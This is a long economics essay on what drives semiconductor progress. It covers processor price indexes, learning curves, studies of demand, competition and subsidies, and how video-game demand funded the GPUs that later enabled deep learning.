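People who buy computing power care more about price-performance than about transistor density. The American government's price index for processors, the obvious record to use, fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. If the index is right, price-performance had almost stopped improving while transistors were still shrinking on schedule.

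Byrne and colleagues think the index misses falling prices because Intel largely stopped cutting the prices of older chips. The index follows the price of each model from one period to the next and averages the changes. Suppose a chipmaker sells every chip at $300 and each year releases one that is twice as fast. No model ever changes price, so the index stays flat, even though the price of a given amount of speed halves every year. Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor from 2000 and 2001 within a year of release, but cut only about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012 that soon.

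A hedonic index avoids this problem. It uses the chips on sale to estimate how price varies with quality, then calculates how the price of a given quality changes from year to year. Byrne and colleagues measured the quality of Intel's desktop processors by their scores on standard speed tests. They preferred to use only each model's first four quarterly prices, because later list prices might leave out discounts or belong to chips that few people still bought.

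| Average yearly fall in processor prices | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Speed tests, early prices (preferred) | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Speed tests, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

The last row measures quality by features such as clock speed, number of cores and amount of memory on the chip. Byrne and colleagues distrust it because it implies that quality didn't improve between 2010 and 2013, when test scores were still rising. The economist Kenneth Flamm, in *Measuring Moore's Law*, defends using such features, partly because most of them also affect what a chip costs to make.

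Flamm also doubted that Intel was hiding discounts, since its list prices kept the same relation to retail prices after 2006. Byrne and colleagues replied that the largest buyers don't pay retail prices. They cited a report that Intel gave the computer maker Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

The official index is almost certainly wrong for the later years, but the preferred index doesn't measure price-performance either. In the later years of the preferred index, a chip that was 10% faster typically cost about 28% more, so the index counts a 10% gain in speed as a 28% gain. A simpler measure is speed divided by price. Tested speed rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, while the average list price of new chips fell 11% a year, so a dollar bought about 45% more speed each year, before adjusting for inflation. The figure for 2000 to 2004 is 58%, because speed was rising 41% a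 year. Progress therefore slowed, but much less than the official index suggests.

The estimate of r depends heavily on the choice of index. If research effort was still growing 6.8% a year, the preferred index implies an r of about 8 for 2009 to 2013, and the official index implies about 0.9. Speed per dollar from 2004 to 2013 gives an r of about 5.5, close to the figure for density.

*Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* also raises the possibility that changes in Intel's profit margins, rather than better technology, caused part of the steep fall in processor prices.

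### Learning curves

These estimates all credit progress to research, but it may also come from making more chips. Theodore Wright proposed the learning curve in 1936, from his work on aeroplanes. As a formula, it is

C = aQ^(−w)

Here C is the cost of one unit, Q is the number of units made so far, and a and w are constants. A larger w means a steeper curve. Researchers often compare Wright's law with a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost depends only on time:

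C = be^(−mt)

If Wright's law describes the true cause, selling more chips makes them cheaper sooner, but if Moore's law does, sales don't affect how quickly prices fall.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar panels and beer. They fitted each law to data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. They also tested a law in which cost depends only on the current year's production, as it would if all savings came from economies of scale. It did slightly worse over short periods, which suggests that firms do learn from past production.

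Later tests haven't separated the two laws either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts, and that the two laws usually erred in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, left out production and modelled the cost of each of 53 technologies as falling at its own steady rate, with random shocks. Their model predicted the size of forecasting errors well.

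The laws give such similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production follows

Q = Q₀e^(gt)

Then t = ln(Q/Q₀)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law gives

C = b(Q/Q₀)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. An economist named Sahal had pointed this out earlier, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed it in their data. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w were close to m/g.

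For example, if costs fall 20% a year and cumulative production grows 40% a year, both with continuous compounding, then w is 0.5 and cost falls 29% with each doubling of production. This would be true even if production had no effect on cost.

The laws make different predictions only when production deviates from its trend. If yearly output in this example stops growing, cumulative production is five times as high ten years later. Wright's law then predicts that cost will have fallen to 45% of its starting level, while Moore's law predicts 14%. Such cases would be a good test of the two laws, but production rarely fell much in Nagy and colleagues' data.

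### Why the trends don't show that spending caused progress

The same algebra applies to research. If density grows 35% a year and research grows 6.8% a year, density is proportional to research raised to a power of about 5. Bloom and colleagues' method would therefore give an r of about 5 even if the extra research had contributed nothing.

Erdil and colleagues suggest checking whether data on research explain the pace of progress better than a model in which research has no effect. In the cases they studied, which included computer chess and the American economy, they often could not find a measure of research that passed. This is weak evidence that research doesn't matter, since transistors don't shrink without it. It mostly means that when two series both rise smoothly, the data contain little information about how one affects the other.

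Progress may also have determined spending. Chip firms often treated the doubling of density as a target. The National Research Council's symposium report *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) records Flamm's suggestion that Moore's law might have been a "self-fulfilling prophecy." If firms aimed for a fixed pace and spent whatever it took, research budgets grew because the work got harder. In that case, the 18-fold rise is roughly what it cost to keep up the pace, and it doesn't show what would have happened if firms had spent twice as much. Better chips also brought in more sales, which paid for more research, so spending would have followed progress even without a target.

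Changes in the pace of progress are more informative than a steady trend. After the early slowdown to a doubling every two years, which *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* also describes, progress sped up in the 1990s. Byrne and colleagues report that Intel took an average of 2.9 years to halve the area of a component until 1994, and 1.9 years afterwards. If λ is 1 in the research production function, this speed-up requires research effort to jump by about half and then grow faster than before. Bloom and colleagues' estimate does not use this episode because they treated density growth as constant.

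Even if research did jump in 1994, firms might have spent more because they had found an easier way to shrink transistors. In that case, the discovery would have caused both the spending and the progress. To isolate the effect of spending, economists need cases where it changed for an unrelated reason, such as a new tax credit or a sudden shift in what customers wanted.

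## What statistical studies of firms and markets find

Population ageing is one such case. When a large generation reaches middle age, the market for medicines used by middle-aged people grows regardless of progress in drug research. Economists have no equally clear case for chips, so they rely on models, and their answers depend partly on the assumptions they make.

### Whether a larger market brings more new products

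Acemoglu and Linn used population ageing to test the market-size effect. A good new drug raises sales, so comparing sales with the number of new drugs can't show which causes which. They needed a measure of market size that new drugs could hardly affect. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from 1996 to 1998 to estimate the share of its income each age group spent on each category. They held these shares fixed from 1970 to 2000 and varied only each age group's income, which shifted as the baby boomers grew older. The result, which they called the potential market, is what people would have spent on each category if each age group's spending habits had never changed.

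They then counted the drugs that American regulators approved in each category, in five-year periods. For each 1% growth in a category's potential market, companies brought out 3.8% more non-generic drugs, with a wide margin of error (about 1.6% to 6.1%). For drugs with a new active ingredient, the most innovative kind, the increase was 3.5%.

These responses look implausibly large because they are measured against potential markets, which moved much less than actual ones. Between 1980 and 2000, actual use of a type of drug rose about 4% for each 1% rise in its potential market, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to the actual market. Acemoglu and Linn also checked that this made commercial sense. A 2.5% increase in a typical category's sales was worth about $1.5 billion over the 15-year life of a drug and led to about one more drug, which cost around $800 million to develop.

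Drug approvals followed the size of the market at the time, or its size five years later. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, companies must have been preparing for population changes 10 to 20 years ahead.

The result is fairly robust. For instance, it hardly changes when Acemoglu and Linn allow for public research funding. But it depends on antibiotics, whose main users are young. Without them, the estimate for non-copies falls to 1.7% and is no longer statistically significant.

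The study compares drug categories with one another, which is a bigger limitation when applying it to chips. Companies could have produced the whole effect by moving researchers from young people's drugs to middle-aged people's drugs, without doing any more research. Schmookler's railroad patent data have the same problem. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for changes that affected all categories at once, the estimate fell from 3.8% to 0.2%. They warn that the total amount of research may respond to the total market quite differently from how the mix of research responds. The lower figure isn't reliable either, because other things about the drug industry changed over those 30 years.

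By analogy with drug research, a growing AI market should draw engineers away from other kinds of chips. The drug data provide little evidence on whether it increases chip research as a whole.

### Whether producing more makes products cheaper

Learning curves are hard to test because production usually grows so steadily that its effects look the same as those of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, looked for an exception in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces bought what the fighting required, with little regard to price, and their orders fell as well as rose. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour hours per car kept falling, so high monthly volume can't have been the only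 source of savings.

They estimated the equation

change in log C = −a − b × (change in log Q)

where C is the cost of one unit and Q is cumulative production, as in Wright's law. The constant a is the monthly fall in cost that would have happened anyway, and b is the effect of experience. In wartime log Q grew by very different amounts from month to month, which makes it possible to separate a from b.

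| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production | Share of the decline due to the passage of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle (152 series) | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices for 7 branches of the army | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and the passage of time each explain roughly half of the decline in costs. This is good evidence that demand can lower costs, and that a simple learning curve overstates this effect. The estimate from contract prices is not statistically significant by itself. The split also depends on how much of each product factories had made before the war, which Lafond and colleagues often had to guess. They thought time could account for as much as 70% of the decline.

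The study also had no monthly data on research, which grew very fast during the war, so some of the effect it attributes to experience may come from research. The factories mostly built fixed designs. Boeing settled the basic design of the B-17 bomber after 134 aircraft and went on to build almost 7,000. Chip companies get most of their progress from replacing designs, and this study can't measure that kind of progress.

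*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) is the classic study of learning in chip factories. It covers dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the kind of chip that manufacturers now stack to make high-bandwidth memory. When production of a new DRAM chip begins, as many as 90% of the chips can be faulty, but the failure rate can fall below 10% with experience.

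Irwin and Klenow had quarterly shipments for 32 firms and seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. They knew prices but not costs, and prices also fall when new competitors squeeze profit margins. To separate the two, they assumed that each firm chooses its output by taking its rivals' output as given. This implies that

marginal cost = price × (1 − s/e)

where s is the firm's market share and e measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With e at 1.8, their main assumption, a firm with half the market has costs equal to 72% of the price, and a firm with a tenth of it has costs equal to 94%. (Cost here means the cost of making one more chip, minus the value of what the firm learns by making it.) As rivals enter and the pioneer's share shrinks, the model puts part of the fall in price down to lower margins instead of learning.

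Costs fell 20% on average with each doubling of experience, ranging from 14% to 29% across chip generations. A chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, whether or not the other firm was in the same country. A firm that had made 10 million of the 100 million chips produced so far would therefore have as much experience as if it had made 37 million chips and learned nothing from others. Its costs would fall by about 7% if it alone doubled its cumulative output, and by 20% if every firm did.

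Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation gave a meaningful benefit in the next in only two of the seven cases they tested. Firms could therefore enter the market with a new generation and do well, and several did.

The average learning rate of 20% is more trustworthy than the rates for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average barely changed, but the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. Within one generation, as elsewhere, production and time rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, finds that learning effects are smaller after accounting for firms making several generations at once, and that firms learn fastest early in a chip's life.

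*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues that yields rise because engineers deliberately work to improve them, and that higher volume does not raise them automatically. On this account, some of what economists measure as learning is research. Demand still matters, since a firm with more orders has more reason to pay for the work. Some of the knowledge is also specific to the place where engineers developed the process, so a firm loses part of it when it moves production.

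### What suppliers and rivals contribute

Learning on the factory floor can't explain the faster progress of the 1990s, because processors got better as well as cheaper to make. Pillai (2013), in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, tried to find out which firms were responsible for that progress and for the slowdown that followed. In the model, equipment makers steadily produce improvements that allow smaller transistors, and Intel adopts a new process once several improvements have accumulated. Smaller transistors are faster, and more of them fit on a chip, which a good design can use to increase speed further. The table shows Pillai's estimates for Intel's desktop and laptop processors.

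| | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in processor speed | 28% | 50% | 23% |
| Average years between new processes | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Extra speed from doubling the number of transistors | 44% | 72% | 10% |

Equipment makers caused most of the speed-up. Their improvements arrived about twice as often in the 1990s as before, while Intel's designs got only a little better at using them. After 2000 the equipment kept improving at the same pace, but overheating forced Intel to change its designs. Each reduction in transistor size after that raised speed by only half as much as before.

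Pillai also considered whether the internet boom had caused the speed-up by raising demand for processors. In the model, stronger demand makes Intel adopt new equipment more often, but in smaller steps. The steps didn't shrink, so Pillai rejected this explanation.

That argument is weaker than it looks because the model takes the pace of equipment innovation as given. If rising chip sales had led equipment makers to do more research, the resulting progress would appear in the model as better supply, not as an effect of demand. Pillai had no data on research budgets and left open why the equipment makers sped up. The estimates also rest on only 14 new processes in 37 years. They help show where progress happened, but they can't establish who or what paid for it.

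Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, asked how competition affected Intel. Nobody has observed Intel without AMD, so they built a model of the two firms and fitted it to data on prices, market shares and chip quality from 1993 to 2004. In the model, both firms set prices and research budgets. More research makes an improvement more likely, and the firm that is behind improves more easily because the two firms license each other's technology. Customers already own a processor and decide whether a new one is good enough to replace it.

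When Goettler and Gordon removed AMD from the model, innovation became only 4.2% faster. Processor performance was doubling about every seven quarters, or growing 49% a year, and would have grown about 51% a year without AMD. Customers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year, because Intel would have charged more.

In this model, a monopolist keeps innovating because processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel was competing with the chips it had already sold. When Goettler and Gordon instead treated buyers as if they started afresh with each purchase, the effect of competition on innovation reversed.

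The model's finding about Intel reverses if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or if the market grows quickly. Under either condition, competition speeds up innovation. In a growing market, a monopolist can sell to new customers without outdoing its old chips, while each of two rivals has more to gain by getting ahead. The finding therefore applies to a fairly mature market. It also depends on simplifications, such as each firm selling only one product.

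Unlike the previous two models, a 2020 study of phone processors and smartphones by the economist Chenyu Yang includes large customers with research plans of their own. Yang modelled a dominant chip supplier and several handset makers, all of which invest in better products. Better processors and better phones make each other more valuable, but each firm ignores the benefit to the others when it sets its budget. Yang simulated a merger between the chip supplier and a handset maker and found that it could raise innovation, mostly because the merged firm coordinated its investments.

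### Whether public money adds to private research

Direct government funding of chip research might seem to offer a cleaner test of how research spending affects progress, because politicians set the amount. The best-studied case is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, which the members had to match. It first committed to five years of funding, then renewed it in 1993. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on federal money by fiscal year 1997.

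SEMATECH, the subsidized consortium, could have raised total research spending by committing chip companies to research that also helps their rivals, or lowered it by letting members share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared the research spending of members with that of other American chip companies before and after SEMATECH began. They estimated that joining led members to cut their combined spending by roughly $300 million a year.

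This suggests that the public money replaced private research. In a shorter paper, *Sematech* (1996), the same economists argued that if members were saving money by sharing work, they should be willing to pay for the consortium themselves, and the subsidy would not have brought about any extra research. But the companies chose whether to join, which weakens the comparison. SEMATECH's members were mostly large and long established, and their research budgets might have grown more slowly than those of younger firms even without the consortium.

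Lower spending also does not have to mean slower progress. If SEMATECH's members stopped duplicating each other's work, they could have got the same results for less money. Pillai even cites a suggestion that SEMATECH caused the equipment makers' speed-up by publishing roadmaps of the technical problems firms had to solve next. The timing fits, but there is little other evidence, and Pillai leaves the question for later research. If the suggestion is right, the measured returns to research in the 1990s partly reflect better coordination, and more spending alone would not reproduce them.

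The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a much larger programme, set aside about $11 billion for research and $39 billion for building and equipping factories. The factory money mainly pays for making more chips, or for making them in a different country, so only the research money is directly meant to improve them. Spread over five years, $11 billion is a little over $2 billion a year, about a quarter of what TSMC alone spent on research in 2025. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it was taking back up to $7.4 billion of the research money from Natcast, the non-profit that was supposed to run the main research centre.

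An estimate like Irwin and Klenow's needs several years of data on how firms adjusted their own budgets. Measuring the effect on the chips themselves will take longer, because new manufacturing processes are slow to develop. Even then, economists will struggle to separate the Act's effect on research budgets from the AI boom's, because the two began within months of each other.

### Comparing the effects, and applying them to AI accelerators

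The studies measure such different things that their results can't go on one scale.

| What changes | Estimated result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The market for one type of drug grows 1% relative to others | About 1% more new drugs of that type | Acemoglu and Linn |
| Cumulative production of a military product doubles | Costs fall 4–14% | Lafond and colleagues |
| Cumulative production of a memory chip doubles | Costs fall 20% | Irwin and Klenow (1994) |
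| Equipment makers innovate twice as often | Processor speed grows about twice as fast | Pillai |
| Intel loses its only major rival | Innovation is 4% faster | Goettler and Gordon |
| Chip companies join a subsidised consortium | They spend less on research | Irwin and Klenow (1996) |

Demand probably affects progress mostly through research rather than learning, provided that research budgets follow sales. A 20% fall in cost from learning lets a dollar buy 25% more of the same chip, and much of that gain disappears when the next generation arrives. Doubling research eventually makes chips 8 times as good if research returns are 3, and 32 times as good if they are 5.

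None of the studies measures how closely research spending follows sales across the chip industry as a whole, and the size of the gain depends heavily on this. Suppose that chip sales double permanently and research returns are 5. If research spending also doubles, chips become 32 times as good. If it lags behind sales as much as TSMC's did in 2025, they become about 11 times as good. If it responds as weakly as in the lowest estimate for the drug industry, they become only about twice as good. One year at one company and a doubtful figure from another industry are poor guides, but the true response could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

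Of the drug study's findings, the shift in the mix of research applies best to AI accelerators, because Nvidia's engineers can move from graphics to AI more easily than a drug company can move from antibiotics to heart disease. The finding about timing is less likely to apply. Drug companies could tell decades in advance how many people would be middle-aged, but a few cloud companies buy most accelerators and could all cut their orders in the same year. A chip company that fears this will invest less than its current sales would justify. Large buyers can reduce the risk of sudden cuts by committing to purchases early, which millions of patients cannot do.

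Learning clearly applies to high-bandwidth memory, which is made of the same kind of chip that Irwin and Klenow studied, and it should apply to packaging too. However, new accelerators arrive every one to two years, compared with three to five years for the memory chips in their data, so manufacturers have less time to learn before they start again. TSMC partly makes up for this by gaining experience from manufacturing for both Nvidia and several of its competitors.

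Cheaper production also lowers prices only slightly when the seller's margin is so high. Production accounts for less than a fifth of the price of an Nvidia B200. If learning cut the production cost by 20% and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by less than 4%. In the DRAM market, where many firms competed and prices stayed closer to costs, the same learning would have lowered prices by a much larger percentage.

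The result for Intel and AMD should not be applied to AI hardware. AI companies are mostly adding accelerators instead of replacing old ones, the market is growing very fast, and buyers will pay a great deal for a better chip. Goettler and Gordon's model predicts that a strong rival would speed up innovation under those conditions. The model does not include a customer that can become a rival, as Google did with its TPU. Google can plan its chips, software and data centres together, and that kind of coordination raised innovation in Yang's simulations.

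## How video games paid for the chips that AI came to use

The AI accelerator is a single case, too few for a statistical study, but it has a long history, much of it tied to video games. From the late 1990s until about 2020, gamers were Nvidia's largest group of customers, and for most of that time almost nobody bought a GPU for AI. This history is therefore a fair test of whether a consumer market can advance AI hardware without anyone intending it to.

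### Why games and neural networks need similar arithmetic

A game represents each object as a mesh of triangles. The position of each corner is a list of four numbers, and to move or turn the object, the GPU multiplies this list by a four-by-four grid of numbers, called a matrix. That takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. If a scene has a million corners and the GPU redraws it 60 times a second, the corners alone require 1.7 billion operations a second. The GPU then works out a colour for each of the roughly two million pixels on the screen, which usually takes much more computation. Each corner can be calculated without the results for other corners, and the same is true of pixels, so a chip can process thousands of them at once.

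A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiplications per example, and the chip can do them in almost any order. Small rounding errors rarely matter in graphics or neural networks, because a pixel can be very slightly too red and a network learns well enough from approximate sums.

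Ordinary processors are poorly suited to training neural networks with many layers. As Hooker explains in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), they handle complex instructions well but fetch data through a single channel to memory, and training soon required more data than that channel could carry.

Chips designed for games don't suit neural networks perfectly. Matrices in graphics are tiny, while those in neural networks can have thousands of rows. Chips for neural networks therefore benefit from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which games had little use for.

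### How gamers spread the cost

In November 2006 Nvidia released the GeForce 8800, a gaming card with a new chip called the G80. According to AnandTech's *G80*, the design took four years and $475 million. Hooker says a new chip usually takes two to three years and $30–80 million. Nvidia was already selling millions of gaming chips a year, so it could spread the design cost over many buyers. With hypothetical sales of ten million G80 cards, each gamer's share would be $47.50. If Nvidia had instead designed the chip for scientists and sold a hypothetical 20,000, each buyer's share would have been almost $24,000.

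Gamers also paid for a very large chip. The G80 had 681 million transistors, while Nvidia's previous top chip, made on the same 90-nanometre process, had 278 million. Nvidia had long relied on customers who would pay for large chips. In Acquired's *Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive describes an early chip that the company made as big as it could, with the fastest memory available, at a cost he thought no competitor would be willing to bear.

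Games need fast memory too. In conference slides, NVIDIA (2007) put the growth in graphics memory speed at about 40% a year, faster than the roughly 23% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found across all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025.

### From fixed circuits to CUDA

Early GPUs had separate circuits for each stage of drawing a picture, and programmers could not make them do anything else. Game studios wanted their own lighting, shadows and water, so chip designers gradually let them write short programs, called shaders, which the GPU runs for every corner or pixel. Jensen Huang recalls the next steps in a March 2026 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. Nvidia made its shaders calculate with 32-bit numbers in the standard format that ordinary processors used. Researchers noticed they could now move scientific programs to a graphics card,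 though at first they had to write each calculation as if it were a picture.

GPUs still had separate processors for corners and pixels, so one group could stand idle while the other was busy. Neowin's *History of the GPU* explains that designers had accepted this because corners needed 32-bit precision and pixels only 24-bit, so a processor that could do both jobs would have wasted silicon. Then Microsoft released DirectX 10, a new version of the software that games use to control graphics cards. It required nearly the same functions for both, so merging the processors now saved silicon. This gave Nvidia a commercial reason to build something close to a parallel computer. Its G80, the first PC chip with the unified design, had 128 identical processors that could do fairly general arithmetic.

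Alongside the G80, Nvidia introduced CUDA, a programming system that lets people write ordinary code for a GPU instead of expressing their computations as graphics. Huang had to attract programmers, who prefer to write for computers that many people own, so Nvidia put CUDA on every GeForce card, whether or not the buyer would use it, and taught it at universities. In 2008, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, the company also added 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but games don't.

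Gamers would not pay extra for CUDA. Huang says it raised the cost of making the cards by 50% at a time when Nvidia's gross margin was 35%. On those figures, a card that sold for $100 would have cost $65 to make before CUDA and $97.50 afterwards, leaving almost no profit. He remembers the company's market value falling from $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion.

These figures are probably exaggerated. Nvidia's annual accounts still show a company-wide gross margin of about 35% in fiscal years 2009 and 2010, so the extra cost must have been smaller or have applied to only some cards. The financial crisis and a fault in Nvidia's laptop chips also hurt the company during those years. Still, Nvidia's shareholders did pay for CUDA through lower profits, in the hope of a market that barely existed. Gamers bought enough cards to put CUDA on millions of computers.

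Huang says it took a decade before Nvidia could afford the decision comfortably. *Nvidia tangos with an activist hedge fund* (Kim, 2024) describes restless shareholders in early 2013, when the share price had been roughly flat for four years. In the latest quarter, sales had risen 7% and earnings had fallen 2%. Nvidia, which had about $3 billion in net cash, drew the attention of Starboard Value, a fund that buys shares in companies and presses them to change.

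Huang presents the path from shaders to CUDA as a plan to turn a graphics company into a computing company, while Hooker calls the use of GPUs for neural networks a "hardware fluke". Both can be right, because Nvidia planned to sell parallel computing, though not specifically for AI. Huang also uses a version of the market-size effect to explain why he wanted to move beyond graphics, saying that "the market size also dictates your R&D capacity".

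### Neural networks on gaming cards

Hooker traces neural networks on GPUs to papers from 2004, before CUDA existed. Researchers mostly used gaming cards because they were cheap and easy to get. According to Huang, many researchers played games and already built their own PCs, and some university labs assembled clusters from PC parts. He told Sequoia Capital that anyone who added a GeForce card to a computer essentially had a "personal supercomputer".

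The best-known result came in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in a yearly contest to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures, which took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. Kris Yotam's wiki gives the card's launch price as $500, so the pair cost about $1,000. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for about 15% of the test pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Other researchers in the field soon switched to neural networks.

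The Toronto team's cards had only 3 gigabytes of memory each, so the researchers had to split the network across the cards. They expected their results to improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and larger collections of pictures. They could count on faster GPUs at the time because gamers kept buying new ones.

Hooker also compares two efforts to train a network to recognise cats. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Software may explain some of the difference, since researchers had also found better ways to divide the training among chips, but the difference is so large that software is unlikely to explain all of it.

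### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. Researchers described backpropagation, the standard method for training them, in the 1960s, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989, researchers had combined it with the kind of network that AlexNet later used. Most AI researchers still took about three decades to accept that deep networks were promising.

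A series of essays in the early 1980s argued that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware, and several groups tried to build it. Many of their machines were better suited to the logic programs that dominated AI at the time than to neural networks. The company behind the best-known one, the Connection Machine of 1985, went bankrupt after its American military funding ran out. Some chips from the 1990s did suit neural networks, but their makers couldn't afford to keep redesigning them. Hooker blames the lack of a consumer market, which left too few buyers to cover the cost. Economic theory predicts this break-even problem for specialised chips.

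Hardware can't explain the whole eight-year delay between the first neural networks on GPUs and AlexNet. GPUs became much faster and easier to program during that time, but researchers also needed large collections of labelled pictures, and the contest that AlexNet won only began in 2010. Hooker similarly argues that a breakthrough needs several things to go right at once.

Her argument also implies that gaming may have affected the direction of AI research as well as its speed. Once neural networks had succeeded on GPUs, companies designed more chips for matrix multiplication, which made other methods harder to try. Capsule networks, for example, which were meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have done better with hardware designed for them.

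### What would have happened without games

Hooker warns that it is hard to say how an idea would have fared on different hardware, but a rough calculation for AlexNet shows how much the gaming cards helped. Its two GTX 580s could in theory do 3.2 trillion operations a second, while a good desktop processor of the time could do about 0.2 trillion. At the same fraction of peak speed, training on the processor would have taken about three months instead of five or six days. Processors were then improving by 22–29% a year, depending on the test. At that rate, a single processor would have taken another 11 to 14 years to match the two cards.

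That is an upper limit on the delay, because a well-funded lab could have linked 16 desktop computers. Getting the result this way would have taken longer and cost more, and the neural network would have been harder to divide among the machines. Google already had thousands of processors and later developed its TPU quickly, but it had a reason to build the TPU because neural networks already worked well, as researchers had shown largely on GPUs.

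Film studios, engineers and scientists also wanted fast graphics or fast arithmetic, and might have paid for parallel chips if gamers had not, but there were far fewer of them. Without games, deep learning would probably have arrived several years later, with large companies doing more of the early work. A student who can train a network in a week can test an idea, find the mistake and try again dozens of times a year, but only four times if each run takes three months.

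### What gamers did not pay for

Modern accelerators contain several important parts that games did not need. Nvidia's first tensor core, released in 2017, could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in each clock cycle. That is 64 multiplications and 64 additions, compared with one of each for an ordinary GPU core. Nvidia added tensor cores to its gaming cards a year later and then had to find a use for them in games.

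AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics, helped develop high-bandwidth memory and first sold it in a gaming card in 2015. The memory was too expensive for most gamers, and gaming cards have mostly kept a cheaper type called GDDR. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia has used high-bandwidth memory in its data-centre GPUs since 2016. AI companies and other data-centre customers therefore paid for most of its later development.

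Fast links between chips matter even less to gamers, who nearly always use one card. Training a large AI model, however, can take thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia introduced a fast connection called NVLink in 2016, and in 2020 it bought Mellanox, which made networking equipment for supercomputers and data centres.

Still, gamers helped pay for these parts indirectly. In the fiscal year before Nvidia released its first GPU with high-bandwidth memory and NVLink, gaming brought in 56% of its revenue and data centres 7%. Data centres and the prospect of AI gave Nvidia the incentive to develop the new parts, but much of the cash came from gamers, whereas in most booms the same customers provide both.

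### How AI overtook gaming

The table shows Nvidia's revenue from its annual reports, including the fiscal 2026 results from NVIDIA (2026). The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2016 mostly covers calendar 2015.

| Period | Total revenue | Gaming | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
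| Fiscal 2016 | $5.0 billion | $2.8 billion (56%) | $0.3 billion (7%) |
| Fiscal 2020 | $10.9 billion | $5.5 billion (51%) | $3.0 billion (27%) |
| Fiscal 2023 | $27.0 billion | $9.1 billion (34%) | $15.0 billion (56%) |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $11.3 billion (9%) | $115.2 billion (88%) |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $16.0 billion (7%) | $193.7 billion (90%) |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Less than $8.2 billion (7%) | $107.6 billion (93%) |

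Gaming did not shrink. Its revenue grew almost sixfold between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2026, but data-centre revenue grew more than 500-fold.

The last figure for gaming is only an upper limit. Nvidia stopped reporting gaming separately in fiscal 2027, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA moves gaming segment under edge computing*. It now counts gaming cards and console chips as part of "edge computing", together with workstations, cars and robots, so growth in that category is a poor measure of demand from gamers. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, edge computing grew 29% from a year earlier because workstations sold well, while high memory prices held back sales of consumer PCs.

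### What the AI boom has done to gamers

Gamers now compete with AI companies for parts, above all for memory. Manufacturers make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips on the same kind of silicon wafer as the memory in gaming cards. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that high-bandwidth memory sells for about 30% more, so manufacturers have been switching to it. A Samsung executive expects it to take up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. Nvidia has signed multi-year memory contracts, mostly for data centres, while the companies that build its gaming cards struggle to find enough memory.

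PC Gamer's *We expect supply constraints to be the headwind to gaming in Q1* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying in February that demand was still strong but that limited supply would hold gaming back.

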